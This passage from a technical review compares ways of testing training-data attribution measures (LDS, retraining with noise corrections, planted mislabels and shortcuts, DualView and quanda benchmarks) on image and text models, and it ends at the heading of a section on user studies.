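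Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, applied this test to CIFAR-10. For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images (at most 0.5%) was enough to make the network misclassify the image. The removed images were chosen separately for each test image. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, repeated the test with TRAK scores. Scores from 100 networks worked about as well for choosing which images to remove as datamodels that required 50,000 networks.

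These counts are upper bounds on the number of deletions needed to change a prediction. If deleting 250 images changes it, deleting 100 better-chosen images might have been enough. A different group of 250 might also change the prediction when the chosen group doesn't. The test therefore works best for comparing measures. The better measure changes more predictions with the same number of deletions.

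These tests also need a random control, because deleting any large group of examples may damage a model. Quirke and colleagues included one when they used MAGIC to find the training text that most improved a seven-billion-parameter language model's answers about biosecurity. Leaving out the top 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words) raised the evaluation loss by 0.062, while leaving out a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

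A stricter version also checks the predicted size of the effect. For each test image, Ilyas and colleagues deleted 30 groups of 10 to 1,280 training images. They chose some groups by datamodel scores and others by influence functions, TracIn or distance between embeddings. The predicted and actual changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a collection of satellite images. Part of this correlation is easy to achieve, because the figures pool all test images and group sizes, and deleting 1,280 helpful images has a larger effect than deleting 10.

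Researchers can also reverse the test by keeping only the highest-scoring examples and deleting everything else. Tailor and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, choosing examples that scored highly across 500 images from the test set. A network trained on 500 random images classified 30.8% of the remaining test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for 500 images chosen by influence functions and 15.7% for 500 chosen by TRAK. The selected sets did worse largely because they contained too many images of some classes and too few of others. Evidently, removing a group of examples can damage a prediction even when that group is not enough to train an accurate model.

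### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses random subsets in place of the top examples. A measure predicts the output of a network trained on a subset $S$ by adding up the scores of the examples in it:

$$g(S) = \sum_{i \in S} R_i.$$

The researcher draws $M$ random subsets of equal size, trains networks on each, and records the average output $F(S)$ on the test input. The score is the Spearman correlation between predictions and results:

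$$\text{LDS} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\Big(\{g(S_1), \dots, g(S_M)\},\; \{F(S_1), \dots, F(S_M)\}\Big).$$

Suppose the training set has six examples, with scores of 4 for A, 3 for B, 1 for C, 0 for D, −1 for E and −3 for F. The table shows five subsets of three, with invented outputs.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 7 | 2.9 | 1 | 2 |
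| A, C, E | 4 | 3.1 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C, F | 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 4 |
| A, E, F | 0 | 1.2 | 4 | 3 |
| D, E, F | −4 | −0.5 | 5 | 5 |

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and

$$\text{LDS} = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 4}{5 \cdot (5^2 - 1)} = 0.8.$$

The LDS depends only on the order of the sums. Doubling every score or adding 10 to each would leave the LDS at 0.8, so a high LDS does not mean the scores give the right size of effect.

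Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each containing half of the training data, and trained five networks on each to average out some of the noise. They averaged the LDS over 2,000 test inputs. Their test takes 500 networks, far fewer than the 50,000 that a full leave-one-out test on CIFAR-10 would need, and the same 500 work for every test input and measure.

A measure can have a good LDS and still rank the wrong image first when picking an example to show the user. The LDS tests predictions made by summing the measure's scores for every training example in the subset, and these can be accurate if thousands of small effects are roughly right.

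The size of the subsets also matters, particularly when the training data contains near-copies. A random half of the training set omits all twenty of the almost identical cat photographs from one burst only about once in a million draws, so an LDS based on halves almost never tests the effect of removing them all. A random tenth omits them all in about 12% of draws. Ilyas and colleagues saw a related effect when they fitted datamodels to subsets of different sizes. For one test image, the datamodel fitted to 10% subsets found a set of near-duplicates that the one fitted to 50% subsets missed. They suspect that smaller subsets bring out the effects of larger groups, although for some other images the datamodel fitted to larger subsets found the closer matches.

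### Three sources of error in the score

The LDS is an estimate, though researchers often treat it as the correct answer. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) separates three sources of error in the LDS and derives a correction for each.

**Noise from retraining.** Two networks trained on the same subset give different outputs because their random seeds differ. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of the expected output across subsets, which is the signal a measure should predict, and let $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the variance between seeds. If $\lambda = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 / \sigma_F^2$ and the researcher averages $R$ seeds per subset, the Pearson version of the score shrinks from its true value $\rho$ to

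$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}.$$

For a ResNet-9 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ at 3.43, so the noise has more than three times the variance of the signal. With the usual five seeds, a measure that predicted the expected outputs perfectly would score only

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3.43/5}} \approx 0.77.$$

Drawing more subsets would not raise this figure. The next table shows the same formula applied to other numbers of seeds and to the two language models in the study. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and WikiText-2 is a collection of Wikipedia text.

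| Model and data | Noise ratio $\lambda$ | Perfect score, 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The language models are probably less noisy because every run fine-tunes the same pretrained network, whereas the image classifier starts from random parameters. Because the noise differs, an LDS of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 does not indicate the same accuracy as 0.4 on QNLI. Comparing measures on the same retrained networks is safer, since the noise lowers all their scores by roughly the same proportion.

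The correction uses the differences between seeds to estimate $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, then subtracts $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ from the observed variance of the averaged outputs. In units where the signal has a variance of 1, the five-seed averages on CIFAR-10 have a variance of 1.686, and subtracting 3.43/5 brings it back to 1. The covariance between predictions and outputs needs no correction because the noise is independent of the predictions. Two seeds per subset are enough for the correction.

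Without the correction, a researcher with a fixed budget has to trade more seeds against more subsets. Even with the best balance, Vary and colleagues can only guarantee that the error falls in proportion to $N^{-1/3}$, where $N$ is the total number of retrained networks. With the correction, it falls in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$. At those rates, cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many networks without the correction and 100 times as many with it.

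**Noise in the measure.** The scores vary as well, because they depend on which trained network the program used and sometimes on random projections. Averaging the scores from several networks usually improves the LDS, but it is expensive to find out by how much. If $c$ is the ratio of noise to signal in the scores, the score for an average of $E$ networks follows from the score for a smaller number $K$:

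$$\rho_E \approx \rho_K \sqrt{\frac{1 + c/K}{1 + c/E}}.$$

With just two networks, these forecasts came within 0.008 of the measured values on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2, but TRAK's scores on CIFAR-10 varied so much that the forecast needed five networks.

**Too few subsets.** The usual Spearman formula gives a biased result when the number of subsets is small. Averaging over thousands of test inputs removes random error but leaves this bias in place. A correction from 1948 combines the Spearman correlation with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the same order under both rankings minus the share in the opposite order:

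$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(M+1)\,\hat\rho - 3\hat\tau}{M - 2}.$$

In the five-subset example, eight of the ten pairs are in the same order and two are reversed, so $\hat\tau$ is 0.6. The corrected score is $(6 \cdot 0.8 - 3 \cdot 0.6)/3 = 1.0$, although the ranks did not match perfectly. The correction is accurate on average but not for every test input. On CIFAR-10, corrected scores from 32 subsets were as accurate as uncorrected scores from 96. With four subsets, the typical error was 3.2%, measured against the score from 300 subsets.

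Vary and colleagues also used two seeds per subset to reconstruct the score that five seeds would have given, so that new results could be compared with published ones. The method was as accurate as the standard procedure and used two to five times fewer retrained networks.

The noise corrections apply to Pearson correlations, and converting them to Spearman correlations assumes that predictions and outputs are jointly normal. This isn't quite true for the language models, although the average discrepancy stayed below 0.006 in all 220 settings tested. The study also required far more retraining than users of its method need to do, with 12,000 networks for CIFAR-10 alone. The outputs are public, so others can test a new measure on them without retraining those networks.

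The noise ratio also helps explain why the leave-one-out test failed on neural networks. If effects add up, an example that changes the output by $\tau_i$ and appears in half of the subsets contributes $\tau_i^2/4$ to the signal variance. Suppose one CIFAR-10 image accounts for 1% of that variance, which is a lot for one image in 50,000. Its effect is then $0.2\,\sigma_F$, while the noise in a single run is about $1.85\,\sigma_F$, nine times as large. Measuring the effect with a standard error half its size would take nearly 700 networks trained with the image and as many without it. If all 50,000 images had effects of equal magnitude, the noise would be about 200 times as large as each effect.

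### How accurately the newer measures predict retraining

On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues report an LDS of 0.355 for TRAK with 100 independently trained networks. They used five seeds per subset, with the same kind of network and subset size as the later study of noise. Applying that study's noise ratio would raise the score to about 0.46. TRAK therefore predicts the results of retraining better than the published score indicates, but still far from perfectly.

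According to the mathematical analysis in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), treating the network as linear introduces substantial error but still lets TRAK separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy even that ability. The formula for removing an example from the linear model adds almost no error. The proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they do not directly apply to most modern networks.

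Quirke and colleagues compared four measures by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, on WikiText and retraining it 400 times. EK-FAC is a version of influence functions that approximates the Hessian layer by layer. TrackStar, another version, also compresses the gradients.

| Measure | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

MAGIC's near-perfect result shows that adding up individual effects can work very well in this setting, so the other measures' low scores must come mainly from their approximations or from noise. However, MAGIC has an advantage because it differentiates through one particular training run. Vary and colleagues point out that this software uses the same random seeds for every subset, so the noise that all subsets share cancels out. Averaging over several networks can also bring measures that need less computation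 closer to MAGIC's score. In Vary and colleagues' own GPT-2 experiments, which used different training settings, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten networks reached an LDS of 0.464.

In their 2026 study of methods that follow the training run, Deng and colleagues eliminated training noise from the comparison. They left an example out of a single update, kept every other batch the same, continued to the end of training, and recorded the change in loss. Full leave-one-out retraining instead omits the example every time training would have used it. The table gives the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual changes in loss for networks trained with the AdamW optimizer, at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

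| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
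| | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The learning rate mattered as much as using the formula for the right optimizer. The estimates rely on a linear approximation of each training step, which gets worse as the step gets larger, and the errors build up until training ends. Estimates are therefore least reliable for examples that the network saw early in a long run with a high learning rate. Differences in computer arithmetic contributed little to the error.

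These results make it hard to generalize about how accurate a measure is. The same formula had a correlation of 0.09 or 0.79 on the same convolutional network, depending on a setting that its developer chose for other reasons. Deng and colleagues provide a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. The estimates had correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so a program could use them to warn users about unreliable scores.

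### Similarity measures in the same tests

Grad-Cos nearly always chose an example with the predicted label, while influence functions often did not. Retraining tests do not reproduce this ranking. The next table compares the average success rates in the identical class test with two results from retraining. The LDS grades for neural networks come from *dattri*. The last column shows how well each measure's scores agreed with datamodel scores on CIFAR-10, as reported by Park and colleagues. They tested TracIn and a cosine version of it instead of Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos.

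| Measure | Identical class test | LDS on neural networks | Correlation with datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | 0.996 | Better than random | 0.03 (cosine version of TracIn) |
| Grad-Dot | 0.70 | Better than random | 0.00 (TracIn) |
| Influence function | 0.37 | Better than random | 0.03 |
| TRAK | Not tested | Much better than random | 0.26 |

Normalizing the gradients greatly changed the results of the identical class test but made almost no difference here. Park and colleagues found that the cosine version of TracIn generally had an LDS indistinguishable from TracIn's. This makes sense because vector length matters for estimating influence. TRAK did best in both retraining columns, though it had the advantage of using up to 50 networks in one comparison and 100 in the other. The influence functions in the last column used only the network's last layer, which may have put them at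 a disadvantage.

Embeddings do better when the test removes the top examples as a group. Park and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. For each of 100 test pairs, they deleted the 400 highest-scoring training pairs and retrained the model. The similarity between the test image and its caption fell by 0.36 when they chose the pairs with TRAK, a gradient measure, and by 0.11 when they used embedding similarity. Deleting the pairs chosen with TracIn, another gradient measure, had no significant effect.

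Tailor and colleagues made the fairest comparison of this kind, because all the candidates came from the test input's own class, so labels could not give any measure an advantage. They deleted the chosen examples, retrained, and counted how many correctly classified test inputs the new network got wrong. Their own scores, which measure lost information, did best on Fashion-MNIST (photographs of clothing) and on CIFAR-10, where TRAK came very close. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, EK-FAC did best when few examples were removed. Last-layer cosine and Grad-Dot never came close to first, although last-layer cosine had done far better than TRAK at finding the training images with a planted pattern.

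An experiment with a language model shows the same kind of reversal. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the model on short texts that state facts, then searched for the texts behind each fact it had learned. The benchmark counted a text as correct if it stated the fact. BM25, a search method that matches words without using the model, scored 0.77, compared with 0.42 for TRAK and 0.09 for TracIn. They then deleted the chosen texts and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy on the facts fell by 34% without TRAK's texts but by only 10% without BM25's. Even deleting every text that stated the facts lowered accuracy by only 12%. The model may have combined facts from several texts, or learned patterns of wording, such as how a nationality's name follows from the country's name.

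Influential examples often resemble the test input. Datamodels, which predicted the results of retraining better than the other measures tested on CIFAR-10, consistently gave their largest weights to training images that looked like the test image. The positive weights mostly supported the test image's class, and the most negative weights generally went to similar images from other classes. Park and colleagues likewise found that the great majority of TRAK's most helpful examples had the same class as the test input.

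Ilyas and colleagues also used datamodels to search for test images that show the same scene as a training image. On the satellite images, where location data showed which images matched, datamodels found more of these than a comparison of embeddings did. Influence functions often failed to find similar images. Their poor results in the label-matching tests may therefore be due more to their approximations than to influence itself. When researchers measure influence accurately, similar images of the same class tend to rank highest, with exceptions such as the dog images that Koh and Liang found helpful.

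### What retraining leaves open

A standard LDS compares scores with outputs averaged over several random seeds, whereas a user wants an explanation of one network. Suppose that seven of ten networks trained on the same data label a photograph "cat", three label it "dog", and the user has one of the three. A measure that predicts the average correctly will identify the examples that push networks towards "cat" or "dog" in general, but it cannot explain why this network labels the photograph "dog". Park and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that the training data cannot explain a difference caused by the seed. They are right about the data, but the user may still want to know which examples mattered in the run that produced the network. MAGIC can identify those examples if someone can repeat the run.

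Retraining also cannot test whether the chosen examples are similar to the input. A low LDS for an embedding measure is a reason not to describe its examples as causes of the prediction, but they may still be similar to the input.

The size of an effect also doesn't indicate whether anyone will find the example convincing. One of the CLIP test pairs shows giraffes, with a caption that does not mention them. Embedding similarity selected other photographs of giraffes. TRAK's most helpful pairs had captions containing the phrase "a couple of animals", and some of their photographs showed no giraffes. A user who saw only the pictures might well prefer the giraffes, even though deleting TRAK's choices had a much larger effect on average.

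## Tests with planted faults and comparisons across several tests

A researcher can retrain a network to find out which training examples mattered, or plant a cause in the data before training and check whether a relevance measure finds it. The planted cause is usually either a set of wrong labels or a shortcut, meaning a visual mark that appears only on training images of one class. These tests need one trained network instead of hundreds, and the researcher knows the right answer in advance, provided that the network learned from the planted examples.

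### Finding mislabelled examples

The researcher changes the labels of some randomly chosen training examples, trains the network, and ranks the training set with the relevance measure. A good measure should put the mislabelled examples near the top.

A relevance measure scores a training example against a test input, but this ranking needs a single score for each training example. Bareeva and colleagues normally use self-influence, which is an example's score when it is also the test input. Yolcu and colleagues sum the absolute scores over all test inputs. They wanted one rule for every measure, because earlier authors had each used a different rule for their own method.

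The self-influence rule can't rank training examples by Grad-Cos or by cosine similarity between embeddings, because every example has a cosine of exactly 1 with itself and the whole training set ties. Testing these two measures requires the summed scores. The rule can be used with Grad-Dot, because an example's score against itself is the squared length of its loss gradient, which is large if the network fits the example badly.

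To turn the ranking into a number, let $F(k)$ be the share of mislabelled examples found among the first $k$, and let $A$ be the average of $F(k)$ over all positions. Yolcu and colleagues rescale this area using the best and worst possible rankings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A - A_{\min}}{A_{\max} - A_{\min}}.$$

Suppose that two of ten examples are mislabelled and rank first and fourth. Then $A$ is 0.85, the best possible value is 0.95 and the worst is 0.15, so the score is 0.875. Counting pairs gives the same result, because the mislabelled example ranks higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of a mislabelled and a correctly labelled example. The score is therefore the probability that a random mislabelled example ranks above a random correctly labelled one.

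A random ranking scores 0.5, and neither group of researchers sets a pass mark. A score far below 0.5 is still informative, because reversing the ranking turns a score of $s$ into $1 - s$.

Even a high score can leave many images to check. If 3% of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 are wrong, a score of 0.907 means that a mislabelled image has, on average, about 4,500 correctly labelled images ranked above it.

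Bareeva and colleagues say the test assumes that a mislabelled example gives the network strong evidence for its changed label. But a measure can do well when this is false. If the network never fits the changed label, the example keeps a large loss and is easy to find, although it may have had little effect on any prediction. But if the network memorises the label completely, the loss gradient shrinks, and Grad-Dot may miss an example that did affect predictions.

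The test also doesn't require a test input. Ranking the training examples by their own loss would probably find many of the changed labels, but it wouldn't help a user who asks about one prediction. A good result is evidence that a measure helps clean a dataset, not that it helps explain a prediction.

Random label changes are also probably easier to find than real errors. A photograph of a cat labelled "truck" contradicts almost everything else in the training set. Human annotators more often confuse classes that look alike, such as leopards and cheetahs, and the network may assign those wrong labels a fairly high probability.

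### Finding a planted shortcut

Koh and Liang gave a single example of a mismatch between training and test data that influence functions could help to diagnose. Yolcu and colleagues turned the idea into a general test, which they call domain mismatch detection:

1. Mark 30% of the training images in one class with a square frame and a small square in the middle, without changing their labels. The class was the digit 2 in MNIST and birds in CIFAR-10.
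2. Train the network.
3. Set aside the test images of that class and add the mark to all the others.
4. Keep the marked test images that the network assigns to the class from step 1.
5. Check whether the top example for each is a marked training image.

For instance, if the network labels a marked 7 as a "2", a measure passes if its top example is a marked training image of a 2 and fails if that example is an unmarked 2, even though the unmarked image's label matches the prediction.

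With ten equal classes, the marked images make up 3% of the training set, so a random choice passes 3% of the time, which Yolcu and colleagues report as the chance rate. Picking a random example with the predicted label would pass 30% of the time, because the marked images are all in that class and make up 30% of it. A measure that uses labels can therefore score ten times the published chance rate without detecting the shortcut.

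Step 4 is meant to confirm that the network relies on the mark, but it also keeps images that the network would have misclassified anyway. On CIFAR-10, only 72 test images remained, which Yolcu and colleagues attribute to the network's robustness to the mark. They had about 7,200 test images of other classes, or 3,600 if they used the same 4,000 images as in their other tests. At about 86% accuracy, the network would label roughly 110 of the 7,200 images, or 55 of the 3,600, as birds if it spread its mistakes evenly over the classes. Most of the 72 may therefore be ordinary mistakes. A stricter filter would keep an image only if adding the mark changed its predicted label to "bird".

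The test images and the correct answers also contain the same frame, so a comparison of raw pixels might pass the test without using the network. Yolcu and colleagues did not include this comparison as a control.

About 1,500 of the bird images in the training set carry the mark, so removing one would hardly weaken the shortcut, and a measure of influence can fail this test for that legitimate reason. Deleting all the marked images and retraining would show whether the shortcut caused the predictions, but not which marked image should rank first.

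Bareeva and colleagues score the whole ranking instead of the top example. At each marked image, they compute precision, the share of images up to that point that are marked. The final score, average precision, is roughly the mean of these values. Changing the score can change which of two measures does better. Suppose that three of ten training images are marked, and one measure ranks them 1st, 9th and 10th while another ranks them 2nd, 3rd and 4th. Only the first passes the top-example test, but its average precision is 0.51, compared with 0.64 for the second. The top-example test is suitable for a program that shows one image, while average precision is more useful to a developer who wants to find all the marked images.

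### Four tests of the same measures

In their 2024 paper on DualView, Yolcu and colleagues ran both planted-fault tests alongside the identical class and subclass tests. They used a network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. For the mislabelling test, they changed 30% of the MNIST labels but only 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels, because the deeper network was hard to train with more wrong labels.

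Each cell gives the result on MNIST, then on CIFAR-10. Gradient similarity here is the paper's version of the measure by Charpiat and colleagues, not Grad-Dot or Grad-Cos. The compressed version shortens each gradient to 128 numbers. The values in the label lookup row are calculated, assuming that the subclass test merged the ten classes into two groups.

| Measure | Class | Subclass | Mislabelled examples | Shortcut |
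|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualView | 0.979 / 0.868 | 0.663 / 0.486 | 0.709 / 0.826 | 0.758 / 0.430 |
| Influence function, last layer | 0.107 / 0.835 | 0.096 / 0.480 | 0.991 / 0.907 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Representer points | 0.763 / 0.614 | 0.300 / 0.358 | 0.499 / 0.532 | 1.000 / 0.597 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.979 / not run | 0.975 / not run | 0.030 / not run | 0.977 / not run |
| Gradient similarity, compressed | 0.979 / 0.868 | 0.968 / 0.841 | 0.108 / 0.276 | 0.947 / 0.500 |
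| Random choice | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Label lookup | 1.00 | 0.20 | Not applicable | 0.30 |

The ranking of influence functions changed most between tests. They were the best measure for finding mislabelled examples on both datasets and the worst for finding the shortcut, where they never selected a marked image. On MNIST, gradient similarity had near-perfect results in the subclass and shortcut tests but the lowest score for finding mislabelled examples. The rankings in the subclass and mislabelling tests have a Spearman correlation of −0.9 across the five measures on MNIST and −0.4 across the four on CIFAR-10. Very few measures were compared, but the results give no sign that a measure's success in one of these two tests predicts success in the other.

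The score of 0.030 for gradient similarity is far from random, since reversing the ranking would give 0.970, almost as good as influence functions. Mislabelled examples probably score low because they resemble neither the test inputs of their true class nor those of their labelled class. If a 7 has the label "2", its gradient describes how to raise the output for "2" on an image with the features of a 7. Test images of 7s share only the features, and test images of 2s share only the output. A developer could therefore look for label errors among the examples with low similarity to all test inputs.

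DualView was best or second best in five of the eight comparisons, counting ties. Yolcu and colleagues conclude that it is the only measure that performs competently in every test. All its scores in the table beat random choice, but that conclusion depends on giving the mislabelling test equal weight. Averaged over the four tests, DualView comes first on both datasets. Without the mislabelling test, gradient similarity averages 0.98 on MNIST, compared with 0.80 for DualView, and its compressed version averages 0.74 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.59 for DualView.

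The shortcut results on CIFAR-10 look weaker next to the label lookup. Picking any bird at random would have found a marked bird for about 22 of the 72 test images. DualView found one for 31, representer points for 43, and influence functions for none. Zero is far below the label lookup, but choosing training images at random would also give zero about one time in nine. The zero for influence functions on MNIST is stronger evidence of a real failure, assuming that many more test images passed the filter there.

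Some of the other scores probably depend on how the researchers ran the test. In the class test, DualView and both versions of gradient similarity score exactly 0.979 on MNIST, and DualView and the compressed version both score 0.868 on CIFAR-10. Such ties over 4,000 test images are unlikely to be coincidences. It would explain them if these measures always selected an example with the predicted label but the program compared it with the true label. Each score would then equal the network's accuracy. The last layers that Yolcu and colleagues fitted for DualView had similar accuracies, up to 0.982 on MNIST and 0.863 on CIFAR-10. The researchers describe a check against the explained class, so this is only an inference, but if it is right, the tied measures would have perfect scores when checked against the predicted label.

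Representer points found mislabelled examples about as well as a random ranking would, scoring 0.499 and 0.532. This is puzzling because their formula gives more weight to examples that the network fits badly, which should help them do better than random. Yolcu and colleagues note the result but don't explain it.

Influence functions passed the class test 10.7% of the time on MNIST and 83.5% on CIFAR-10. Yolcu and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the last layer, which has far fewer parameters in the MNIST network. Hanawa and colleagues had found a success rate of about 10% on their small CIFAR-10 network. Influence functions can therefore perform close to random or close to the best on the same dataset, depending on the network and which parameters the researcher includes.

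### Why finding label errors conflicts with finding similar examples

A mislabelled example usually has a large residual and a large loss gradient, which raises its score under influence functions and Grad-Dot. This helps developers correct the training set, because the examples that need attention rank highest. It is less helpful for explaining why the network labelled a particular photograph "cat", because the methods return the same few unusual images for other photographs too.

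The most similar training example is sometimes also the most useful one to show. For example, a network may call a leopard a "cheetah" because the training set contains a nearly identical photograph with that wrong label. The conflict arises when a mislabelled example ranks high for test inputs it doesn't resemble.

Developers can often avoid the conflict by using a separate score for each job. For example, they could rank the training set by gradient length to look for label errors and use Grad-Cos to choose examples for a particular prediction. Requiring one score to do both jobs makes the measures look less useful than they are.

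The conflict also depends on whether the network can learn the wrong labels from a pattern in the images. In Tailor and colleagues' experiment, a small pattern on each mislabelled image let the network learn the changed label. Influence functions missed most of these images, while last-layer cosine found nearly all of them. These results resemble the shortcut results more than the mislabelling results, although every planted image had a wrong label. A developer who looks for errors among examples with large losses could therefore miss the errors that the network has learned best.

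### quanda's comparison on Tiny ImageNet

The quanda toolkit has three groups of tests: ground-truth tests such as the LDS, heuristics such as the model randomization test, and downstream tests, which measure whether the scores help with a practical task. Bareeva and colleagues put the class, subclass, mislabelling and shortcut tests in the downstream group. Hanawa and colleagues had presented the class and subclass tests as minimal requirements for any explanation by similarity. If they are treated as practical tasks instead, a measure that fails one may simply be unsuited to that task.

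To demonstrate the toolkit, Bareeva and colleagues planted several faults in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 500 training images each. They made two versions of the dataset:

| Version | Change to the training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A | One label for all kinds of cat and one for all kinds of dog | Subclass |
| A | A yellow box on 20% of the pomegranate images | Shortcut |
| A | 200 added sketches of pandas, all labelled "basketball" | Mixed datasets |
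| B | Wrong labels on 30% of the images | Mislabelled examples |

They then fine-tuned one ResNet-18 on each version for ten epochs (passes through the data). The network for version A classified 56% of images correctly, and the one for version B 43%. They compared influence functions, TracIn, TRAK, representer points and a random baseline.

Bareeva and colleagues present these results as an example of what quanda can produce, and their own caveats make the results a poor basis for ranking the measures. They ran TRAK on a single network, although its designers meant it to average over several and had shown that using only one gives worse scores. To save time, they also limited influence functions and TracIn to the last layer, which they say makes the scores suboptimal. The comparison included no similarity measures, so it does not show whether embeddings or Grad-Cos would have done better.

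Random scores are a weak baseline in these tests, because a measure could beat them by a factor of more than 100 just by giving higher scores to images with the predicted label. About 100 of the 100,000 training images are pomegranates with a yellow box, so random scores have an average precision of about 0.001. One in five pomegranates has a box, so a label lookup would reach about 0.2. In the mixed-dataset test, 200 of the 700 images labelled "basketball" are panda sketches, so a label lookup would reach about 0.29, compared with 0.002 for random scores.

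The choice of network makes the subclass test easier. Before fine-tuning, the ResNet-18 had already trained on ImageNet, the larger collection from which Tiny ImageNet takes its classes. ImageNet labels different kinds of cat and dog separately, so the network had learned to tell them apart before the researchers merged them. A measure may find the right kind of cat by using distinctions that the network would not have learned from the merged labels. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of what the network learned from the merged classes.

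Pretraining may also make mislabelled examples easier to find. A network that already recognises pomegranates will fit a pomegranate labelled "basketball" less readily than a randomly initialised network, so the example is likely to keep a larger loss.

### Agreement between measures

Researchers can compare measures without planting faults by checking whether they select the same training examples. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, did this for text classifiers. Simple retrieval of similar training texts found different examples from those chosen by gradient measures such as influence functions, but the two sets had similar desirable properties. Two measures can therefore select different examples and both be useful, so disagreement is not a reason to discard the one that needs less computation.

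Agreement between measures does not prove that they are accurate either. If damping turns influence functions into something close to Grad-Dot, as Li and colleagues suspected had happened in their language models, the two measures will agree whether or not the influence estimates are accurate.

Labels can produce agreement as well. With two balanced classes, two otherwise unrelated measures have a Spearman correlation of 0.75 if both rank all examples from the predicted class first. A similarity search that ignores labels does not benefit from this effect, so the label alone could explain some of the gap between gradient measures and retrieval on two-class tasks. A researcher can remove this effect by calculating the correlation within the predicted class.

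K and Søgaard found that a measure's top examples change with the network's initial parameters. If two measures' scores come from separately trained networks, a low overlap between their top examples may be due to the networks rather than the measures. Calculating both sets of scores on the same network avoids this problem.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Bareeva and colleagues observe that results from separate studies often can't be compared, because the studies make different assumptions and implement the tests differently. A fair comparison has to keep the following choices the same for every measure, or report how much those choices affect the results.

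A comparison should apply every measure to the same trained parameters. Limiting a gradient measure to the last layer changes what it measures, so the results give little evidence about the full version. One remedy is to run every gradient measure on the last layer as well, since all of them can be computed there. Compression needs a similar check. Yolcu and colleagues compared full and compressed gradient similarity on MNIST and found the success rate in the subclass test fell only from 0.975 to 0.968 with compression. They could not repeat this on CIFAR-10, where the full version took more than an hour and a half for a single test image.

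**Explained label.** The programs that calculate the scores and check the result should use the same label, normally the predicted one. A mismatch would badly distort the results for quanda's networks, which were wrong about half the time.

Sign conventions for influence scores differ. Using the wrong sign replaces the most supportive example with the most opposing one, which the class test would usually reveal. The mislabelling test would miss this error, at least in the version that sums absolute scores, because the ranking doesn't change. Researchers who rely on that test should check the sign separately.

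Restricting the candidate training examples to the predicted class gives a measure an advantage, so researchers can report every measure with and without the restriction. This shows how a measure behaves by default and how well it chooses when all the candidates have the predicted label.

A random ranking is too weak a baseline for most of these tests. Looking up labels and comparing raw inputs are stronger baselines that take almost no compute, and ranking by training loss would serve the same purpose in tests with mislabelled examples. If a measure can't beat the relevant baseline, its score is not evidence that it detected anything the network learned.

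Yolcu and colleagues don't report how much their success rates vary between training runs, so it is unclear whether small differences, such as 0.486 for DualView and 0.480 for influence functions in the subclass test, would persist after retraining. Every measure also has to use the same number of networks per explanation. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* notes that combining several independently trained networks improves gradient measures, so giving one measure ten networks and another measure only one would partly test the effect of averaging. If the aim is to explain one particular network, all the measures should use only that network.

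**Compute.** Time per explanation varied enormously in the DualView study. The table gives the figures for CIFAR-10.

| Measure | Preparation | Time per test image | Additional memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualView | 42 seconds | 0.003 seconds | 21 MB |
| Representer points | 65 seconds | 0.003 seconds | 21 MB |
| Gradient similarity, compressed | 18 minutes | 0.016 seconds | 5,480 MB |
| Influence function, last layer | None | 13 minutes | None reported |

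Explaining 4,000 test images with influence functions, at 13 minutes each, would take about 36 days on one graphics processor. This is one reason researchers test small samples, single networks and last layers, though Yolcu et al. warn that such approximations may fail to capture how the model reaches its predictions. Researchers can compare which measure does best within a fixed limit on computation, or which is most accurate when each has as much computation as it needs. The first comparison is usually more useful to a developer choosing software. A researcher who wants to know whether influence itself makes a good explanation needs the second, because a fast approximation can fail a test that the quantity it approximates would have passed.

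## Studies of how people use example-based explanations

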